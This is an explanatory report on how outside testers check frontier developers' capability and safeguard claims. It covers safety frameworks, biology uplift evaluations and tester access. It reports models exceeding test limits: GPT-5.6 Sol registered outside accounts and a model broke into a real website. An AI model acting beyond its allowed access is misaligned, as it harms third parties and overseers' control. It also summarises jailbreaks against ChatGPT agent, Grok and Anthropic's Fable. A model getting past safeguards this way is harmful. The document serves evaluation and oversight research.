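# Independent tests of released AI models that contradict developers' capability and safeguard claims

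## What do developers claim about a model, and what would contradict it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before release for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. They then publish a conclusion that either the model is not capable enough to add much to the danger, or it may be but has adequate safeguards. After release, academics, government institutes, security researchers and journalists run their own tests, and some report results that seem to conflict with the company's conclusion. Whether they do conflict depends on exactly what the company claimed, and the claims are narrower and more hedged than a reader might expect.

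### Safety frameworks and determinations

A company draws these conclusions under a safety framework it wrote beforehand, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one following a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. They describe the intended logic as "if-then", meaning that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, protections must reach a matching level. The "if" half is usually a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

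At release, the developer makes a determination, a formal conclusion about which side of the threshold the model is on. Either conclusion can permit release. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

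Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that would indicate the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research. If the model has crossed it, a further report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the evidence for each safeguard and the remaining risk, and the panel judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

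Two details in that document matter to anyone trying to prove OpenAI wrong. The panel makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so test scores alone don't decide the outcome. The document also counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

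### One determination in full: ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the level it calls High in biology, so whether ChatGPT agent would reach that level was already an open question when testing began.

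Under OpenAI's definition, a model is High in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Uplift is researchers' term for how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, such as web search. If novices score 40% on a task using search and 60% using the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points, whatever the model scores on its own.

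Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities so that testers can measure them. It covers the choice of prompts, the number of attempts, sometimes further training, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps. OpenAI's framework calls for the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a refusal would hide an ability. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because testers may not have found the right way to elicit it.

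OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results for ChatGPT agent on biology tests. On 350 questions about fixing virology experiments, the model did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the earlier models but below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They found it close to expert level on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

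None of these tests measures whether a novice ends up able to make a weapon, which is what the threshold describes. The closest was a study in which recruits without a specialist background, including contractors trained in sciences other than biology, took quizzes about two dangerous agents, once with search engines and once with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on one quiz was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it; on the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, and the observed effects were well below that, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The participants also used a pre-release version of the product, in what OpenAI presented as a test of its safeguards, so the results are weak evidence about what the model could do with its safeguards off.

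On this evidence, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but it treated the launch as High anyway. It reasoned that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold and that each new gain looked minor by itself, but a series of them could push a model past the threshold without any single test showing when that happened.

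So OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as though it had crossed the threshold, without determining that it had. The company took the same approach with its next flagship, and the *GPT-5 System Card* refers to ChatGPT agent as the precedent. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, describes a general practice of treating models as over a threshold when the company could not rule out a crossing, even without direct evidence of one.

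OpenAI still distinguishes between saying it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold and saying that the model meets it, and different evidence would count against each claim. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the released GPT-6 Astra stated that the model meets the Critical threshold.

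Because OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, it also had to determine that the model's safeguards were adequate. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, and ChatGPT agent had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second, slower model, which judged whether the user could safely see the response. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for suspicious accounts to ban.

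Users try to get past such measures with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. When experienced testers with relevant doctorates wrote the prompts, training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch. The slower monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately hard test set.

OpenAI worried less about a single successful jailbreak than about a universal one, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. Researchers set their own cut-offs for "most", which makes studies somewhat harder to compare. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked once would be of little use. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with access to information that ordinary users lack, found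 seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven. It acknowledged that people might discover others after release, but judged this risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried to find them might lose their accounts, and the company expected to find and fix publicly known ones.

### What would count against a determination

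Suppose a developer has determined that its model is below OpenAI's novice threshold. Outsiders recruit several hundred people with a basic technical education and randomly assign half to use the model and half to use only the tools available in 2021. Both groups attempt harmless laboratory work that closely resembles dangerous work. If the group with the model succeeds far more often, at a level that would have let them make a real threat, the determination is false however careful the developer was, because the study measured what the threshold defines. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the substitute tasks always leave some room for argument.

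Outsiders much more often produce evidence that weakens a developer's determination without refuting it. Suppose a university team gives the same model a better scaffold and its score on a troubleshooting test rises from below the expert average to above it. The developer's conclusion that the model is below the threshold is now less likely to be right, particularly if the low score was a main reason for it. But enabling a novice to build something takes further steps beyond answering questions well, and any of them could fail. OpenAI makes the same point about its own testing, saying that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

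A working universal jailbreak weakens the claim that such attacks are hard to find, but it usually doesn't show that an attacker could keep using it for weeks before the developer bans them or patches it. OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent's safeguards relied on both bans and patches.

Some findings concern something the developer never claimed. Suppose a journalist gets a chatbot to write a page of alarming text about a pathogen and reports it as proof that the company's safety claims were false. The text may be real and the story worth publishing, but if the company predicted that people would find jailbreaks and claimed only that its safeguards kept the risk of mass casualties low, the page doesn't contradict that claim. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for chemical and biological misuse but "cannot make guarantees"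 against attackers who continually adapt.

The same mismatch arises when a test covers only part of a system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model without the filters used in production, and the company notes that these tests measure a single layer. An outside test of the model without those filters also measures only that layer, so it doesn't show whether the whole system would have blocked the answer.

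ChatGPT agent is an odd case by this standard, because OpenAI treated its underlying model as High as a precaution, while admitting that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could give novices substantial uplift. This made the capability claim almost impossible to contradict. Proof of substantial uplift would have supported the precaution, and proof of no uplift would have been consistent with OpenAI's admission. That left only the claim about safeguards open to contradiction.

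Whether a finding contradicts a developer's claim can also depend on how the developer defines harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in its *Preparedness Framework*. A demonstration that a model could help someone kill a hundred people would be directly relevant to the *Frontier Governance Framework* but might fall outside the *Preparedness Framework*.

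### Being wrong and breaking the rules

A result that shows a developer's determination was false does not show whether the developer did what its framework says it will do, which is called adherence. A developer can adhere to its framework and still reach a false determination, or reach a correct one without adhering to it.

A company could run every test its framework calls for, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the best scaffold it can find, then send the results to its review panel and conclude that the model is below the threshold. If a university group invented a better scaffold five months later and showed that the model gives novices a great deal of help with it, the company's conclusion would be wrong even though it had followed its framework.

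Suppose a company's framework requires it to test a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests. The staff test only the ordinary version, whose refusals lower its scores, and the panel approves the release. Outside researchers later find that the model is in fact too weak to be dangerous. The company was right about the model's capability but still broke its framework. Testing the released model could not reveal this, because the evidence is in the company's internal records.

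OpenAI's framework distinguishes safeguard failures from violations of the framework itself. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are still sufficient. Employees can raise concerns about suspected violations of the framework through a separate channel, and the company investigates them. A universal jailbreak that surfaces after release therefore does not by itself breach the framework, but ignoring credible evidence of one would.

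The distinction matters more now that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, and the frameworks were often worded too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

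Developers also change their commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version of Anthropic's policy bound the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. OpenAI has also announced a revision, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Whether a developer broke its framework therefore depends on the version in force when it released the model.

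## Who tests released models, and what can they see?

Anyone with a paid account can test a released AI model. A few organisations get much deeper access, usually before release and on terms they agree with the developer. The kind of access testers have largely determines which of the developer's claims they can support or undermine.

### The testers

Government institutes have some of the best access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found the seven universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent, has a team that specialises in them. Xander Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the team had spent two years working with most of the leading developers to find attacks, report them and help fix them. UK AISI also measures dangerous capabilities, sometimes jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

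Specialist evaluators, many of them nonprofits, focus on one or two kinds of risk. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests models for skills relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI has invited all three to test models before release, and has a similar arrangement with Irregular, a security company that runs hacking tests. Other security companies test models without an invitation, including Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems.

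University researchers mostly use the same apps and programming interfaces as paying customers. Journalists often rely on tests run by others. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) was based on a prompt that Mindgard found and let Axios review, and the New York Times has reported on chatbot transcripts.

These groups can give very different impressions of how easy a model is to jailbreak, even when their reports are accurate. Davies thinks this is partly because they try different things. Developers put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so a model that takes hours to jailbreak on biological weapons may take only minutes on something else.

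### Access before and after release

Most leading commercial models are hosted, so users can reach them only through an app or programming interface. An outsider with an ordinary account therefore tests the whole product, including its filters. This is a good way to check whether the safeguards work on the public, but a poor way to measure capability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 virology questions and answers 45 of the others correctly. Without the refusals it might score anything from 45% to 85%, and the tester can't narrow that range without a jailbreak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how many requests a customer can send may leave too few attempts for a statistically sound result.

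Invited testers can avoid much of this. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside organisations early snapshots of GPT-5 (fixed versions of the model's parameters), versions with fewer safeguards and some of the company's own test results. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate working it produces before it answers.

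SecureBio had access of this kind to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions and supplied several snapshots, including a "railfree" one without trained refusals. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods. The launch version refused one hazardous task outright, while the railfree version set a new high score on it, so a tester with only the launch version would have learned nothing about that ability. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, after OpenAI released the model to a limited group.

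Charnock and colleagues would still call most of this black-box access, because the tester sees only what the model writes. With grey-box access, testers can also do things such as train the model further on their own data or see the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access uncovers abilities that questioning alone misses. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, but that a much more capable model might call for white-box access. In practice the developer decides how much access to give, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access through a programming interface.

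Invited testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. A university group that starts after release can spend months testing. It also tests a version that people use, whereas the developer may change the model after invited testers finish.

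Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions programmes through which people working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Testers of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, need no account and can remove the safeguards without asking.

Outside testers may find it harder in future to get access to models with lowered safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of two outside tests that July. In one test, UK AISI had switched off the cyber filters and allowed internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions, and GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services while trying to get into a simulated network. In the other, run by Irregular, a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and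 a model broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

### What stays hidden

Even invited testers see little of the developer's internal testing. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The assurance had some value, but METR could not use it to check how OpenAI had reached those results. With the full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from weak elicitation.

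Account monitoring is even harder to examine from outside. Anthropic says it may warn users it suspects of violations, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate it. If a researcher jailbreaks a model every day for two weeks and nothing happens to the account, the monitoring may have missed the conversations. It may also have flagged them for a reviewer who hadn't reached them yet, or who recognised the activity as research and took no action. The researcher can't tell which, and doesn't know how many other accounts the company banned or how quickly. This is a serious gap when the case for a model's safeguards relies on bans, as OpenAI's did for ChatGPT agent.

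Outsiders also lack a reliable version history. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists problems evaluators have had, including updates that invalidated earlier results midway through a test and providers that switched to weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded. If a jailbreak works on Monday and fails on Friday, the developer may have patched it, changed the model for an unrelated reason, or changed nothing, since the same prompt can get different answers on different attempts.

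### Terms of use and legal protection

Testing the safeguards on a hosted model usually breaks the terms of use unless the developer has given permission. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its *Services Agreement* for business customers has a similar clause. Anthropic bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization". SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the Grok models, exempts members of an official red team (people a company asks to attack its own system) and anyone with written consent. An undated enterprise agreement from xAI, which created Grok, bars customers from using tools to "benchmark" the service, which, read literally, would also rule out ordinary capability testing.

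A tester who breaks these rules can lose their account partway through a study, and Anthropic's policy also forbids opening another account to get around a ban. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that such terms suppress independent research. Researchers still publish jailbreaks regularly, but nobody knows how many studies the threat of suspension has prevented.

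In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbor to protect testers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect their accounts in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover some academic work on model safety.

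SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported a more general template on 20 January. HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of use and promises not to sue over it, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only research on the company's own systems that the researcher reports to the company. The statement doesn't explicitly guarantee that a researcher's account will stay open, although the exemption ought to remove the main reason for closing it.

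Bug bounties are another way to get permission, but they don't always cover jailbreaks. OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems, announced in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for some of them, including ones on biological risk, and researchers have to apply to join.

American law gives testers little firm protection. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, and CyberScoop describes HackerOne's template as an attempt to offer similar protection for AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office found that the ban on circumventing digital locks does not cover some common testing techniques.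 But the office did not create an exemption, and other techniques may still carry legal risk.

None of the ten state bills on advanced AI reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) makes researchers liable for anything, but none has a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an AI model either. Four of the bills had become law by August 2026. Using a model for security research is different from testing the model itself, though the two overlap when a researcher asks a model for help with hacking to see whether it will refuse. Disclose.io worries that developers with a new legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will make their models refuse more of these ambiguous requests. It presents this as an inference, since the bills do not require such refusals.

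### Confidentiality and withheld details

Invited testers have permission, but they give up some control over what they can publish. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. One treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and requires written approval before any publication. Another exempts noncommercial research on the public version. Depending on the contract, an evaluator might therefore need approval to publish a result from a pre-release snapshot but not to publish the same result from the released model.

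A developer with the right to approve a report for accuracy can protect its secrets, but it also gains some influence over the findings. OpenAI points out that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, though outsiders can't tell how many reports were never published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly strict contract terms could also limit the testing itself by stopping evaluators from following up unexpected findings.

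Testers have their own reason to withhold material, because a working jailbreak or detailed questions about pathogens could help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible by default, and in particular enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits. It makes an exception for hazardous material, an approach UK AISI calls "selective disclosure".

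Much of what a reader needs is harmless to publish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report which claim they were testing, which version and safeguards they used, how many attempts they made and what the testing cost. But without the prompts and answers, the public can't check the grading. The developer may be able to check it if the tester shares the details privately, but it also has the strongest reason to dispute the result.

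### Who gains from the result?

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment, but even they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company if they want early access to its next model. UK AISI has a similar incentive because its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary.

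The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside testing as a way to confirm claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's expertise. A tester hired to confirm a claim may not look as hard for evidence against it as one who doubts it from the start.

Charitable funding would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient. Under the plan, developers would pay into a common fund, so evaluators would still rely on industry money but not on the particular company whose model they were testing.

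Uninvited testers, by contrast, have incentives to report failures. A company like Mindgard can win customers when a famous model fails, academics find a successful attack easier to publish than an unsuccessful one, and journalists want a striking example. These incentives probably affect which results people hear about more than whether the results are true. A developer can check a security company's jailbreak by rerunning the prompt, but when a paid evaluator reports finding nothing alarming, readers have to trust that it looked hard enough.

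Even when a jailbreak works, interested parties can disagree about its importance. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that a call from Amazon's chief executive, along with concerns about Chinese access, had alarmed the US administration shortly before it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable to write proofs of concept, short demonstrations that a software flaw can be exploited. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also builds competing ones, so it had conflicting interests. Anthropic brought in its own outside expert to assess the finding. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised an open letter against the restrictions, said the problem did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security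 company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Neither denied that Fable had written the code, but they objected that security teams need models to do this.

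## Have outsiders found capabilities that developers had ruled out?

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It determined that neither reached High in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The following week, researchers published a virology test on which o3 scored about twice as high as specialist virologists. This is the clearest case of outsiders apparently finding a capability that a developer had ruled out, but it is debatable whether the two results conflict.

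### OpenAI's evidence on o3

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes four biology tests, and o3 did well on several. OpenAI later gave two of them, the virology and protocol tests, to ChatGPT agent. Every model, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average on the virology questions, but only a version of o3 that could browse the web and did not refuse requests beat the median scientist on the protocols. On multiple-choice questions about obscure laboratory know-how, o3 and o4-mini scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for scientists with doctorates, but no higher than the experts' consensus score of 80%.

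The remaining test required long answers about each stage of creating a biological threat. Model versions that did not refuse questions scored above 20% on every stage, while the versions OpenAI planned to release consistently refused the operational planning questions.

OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help and expected models to cross that threshold soon.

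OpenAI concluded that o3 had not crossed the threshold, but did not rule out that it was close. The card does not specify what score on any of the four tests would have changed the decision, so outsiders cannot use a score to show that OpenAI ignored its own cutoff.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university. Chow described the test's design and main results in the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The researchers worked with virologists to write questions about experiments that had gone wrong. A typical question names the virus, the cells it is growing in and the conditions, describes the problem, and asks for the most likely cause. The researchers wanted questions that a web search couldn't answer, including ones that depend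 on what scientists learn from colleagues rather than from papers.

Virologists with doctorates and internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared areas of expertise. o3 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the virologists, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% to 33.6% in the four months between its June and October 2024 versions.

These numbers are impressive, but o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong. A novice may spend two weeks acting on a bad diagnosis without noticing, as an expert might, that it doesn't fit the evidence.

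The results can't have surprised OpenAI much. Chow reports that the researchers had sent their findings to the major developers months earlier, and OpenAI had run SecureBio's 350 questions itself before release. OpenAI's version allowed only one correct option per question, which makes guessing easier and probably explains part of the gap between its human average of 40% and the researchers' 22.1%. But in both tests, o3 was better than the average virologist at diagnosing failed experiments. OpenAI published its own result in the same document where it judged o3 to be below High, so the two sides disagreed about what the score meant.

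OpenAI's response to TIME was about safeguards. The company said that testers had spent a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biology answers and that it had flagged and blocked 98.7% of the unsafe conversations. According to the system card, the 98.7% figure came from a simulation in which OpenAI ran its monitor over 309 unsafe conversations that the testers had already collected. The monitor missed four. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked.

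### Does a high score mean that novices get help?

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, whereas OpenAI's threshold concerns how much the model helps a novice. An expert's question already contains the relevant observations, in the right vocabulary, and often a suitable image. A novice whose cell culture has died may not know which details to mention. Still, the experts' low scores suggest that web search is a poor substitute for the model, at least for troubleshooting.

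The threshold is also vague. AI Lab Watch writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is unclear which capability the biology definition refers to. "Meaningful" assistance could mean that one in fifty novices succeeds only because of the help, or that one in five does.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight developers' biology evaluations two months after o3's release. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other public tests developers commonly used. The protocol questions OpenAI adapted, for instance, come from a test whose designers inserted errors into published protocols and asked the model to find them. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Models had also scored close to the maximum on most public tests,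 so those tests were useless for comparing new models.

Ho and Berg think these tests are more useful for reassurance than for alarm. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but a model that does well may or may not help an amateur, because the tests leave out much of the real work. Developers' private tests might fill the gap, but outsiders know too little about them to judge. For example, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one level of concern at five times that baseline. Taken literally, that would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't publish the scoring scale that might explain this.

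The review concluded that the evidence neither showed nor ruled out that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Anthropic had reached much the same view of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and activated stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought this precaution was largely justified. They also considered o4-mini about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI had placed o4-mini below its threshold in April 2025.

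The two companies used different tests and definitions, so this doesn't prove that either was wrong. But much of the difference seems to lie in the burden of proof. Anthropic asked whether it could clearly rule out that its model was dangerous, while OpenAI asked in April whether its model had reached High. OpenAI moved much closer to Anthropic's approach that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. If it had done the same with o3, which it already considered on the cusp of High, it might well have made the opposite decision.

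Ho and Berg found no published information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk, so outsiders had no decision by these companies to dispute.

### RAND's argument about older models

Brent and McKelvey (2025) made a stronger claim than the virology researchers. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argued that models released in 2024, before o3, could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, published the final version in December 2025, six months after a first version appeared.

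Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the idea that amateurs can't make a weapon because they lack tacit knowledge, the skills that people gain through hands-on practice and can't easily put into words. They say developers' safety assessments rely on this idea and so underestimate the risk. If making a weapon did require such skills, a chatbot couldn't supply them, and assessments could treat good written answers as fairly harmless.

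The RAND authors support this with the case of the Norwegian terrorist who taught himself to make explosives before his 2011 attacks. He had no scientific training, relied heavily on online sources and solved unexpected problems as he went. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, they consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. They then break practical know-how into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can explain each in words.

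Brent and McKelvey tested Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in conversations about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance and that similar help would apply to other viruses.

The conversations show what the models can write, but they don't show that a novice could have asked the same questions, recognised a wrong answer or done the work. The Norwegian case suggests that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical skills from text, which weakens the tacit knowledge objection. But the man in that case used no language model, so it also suggests that such a person can learn a lot from the internet alone, and OpenAI's threshold counts only what the model adds.

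An earlier RAND study, from 2024, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change" the risk of a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached a similar view after reviewing the evidence on models' ability to provide information and help with planning, and noted that information is only one of the things an attack requires. These findings may have been right for earlier models but out of date by 2025, and they don't show that the conversations Brent and McKelvey describe were inaccurate.

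Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, rejects the idea that know-how can be turned into text so easily. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* doesn't name the RAND paper, but it answers this kind of argument. Some tacit knowledge is unconscious, so the person who has it could not write it down. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up.

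Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that designed the weapon, but the factory's staff couldn't produce it until the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. She argues that an amateur with a chatbot would do worse than trained staff with full instructions, particularly because the amateur couldn't tell good instructions from bad ones. She adds that making an agent is an early stage of building a weapon, and that each later stage needs different skills.

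The Soviet factory was trying to produce a weapon for a state programme, though, and a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic would face different problems. Ho and Berg also suspect that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists who discuss the risks don't treat it as more important than other obstacles. Neither side had evidence from novices in a laboratory.

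### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

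The participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. These included o3 and o4-mini, so the trial is directly relevant to OpenAI's April determination, although it can't separate the effect of those two models from that of the others.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Very few in either group completed all three, and the group with AI did slightly worse.

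| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by surveyed experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

AI appeared to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

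Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the last step of assembling DNA. After the trial, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, and used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

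### How both results can be true

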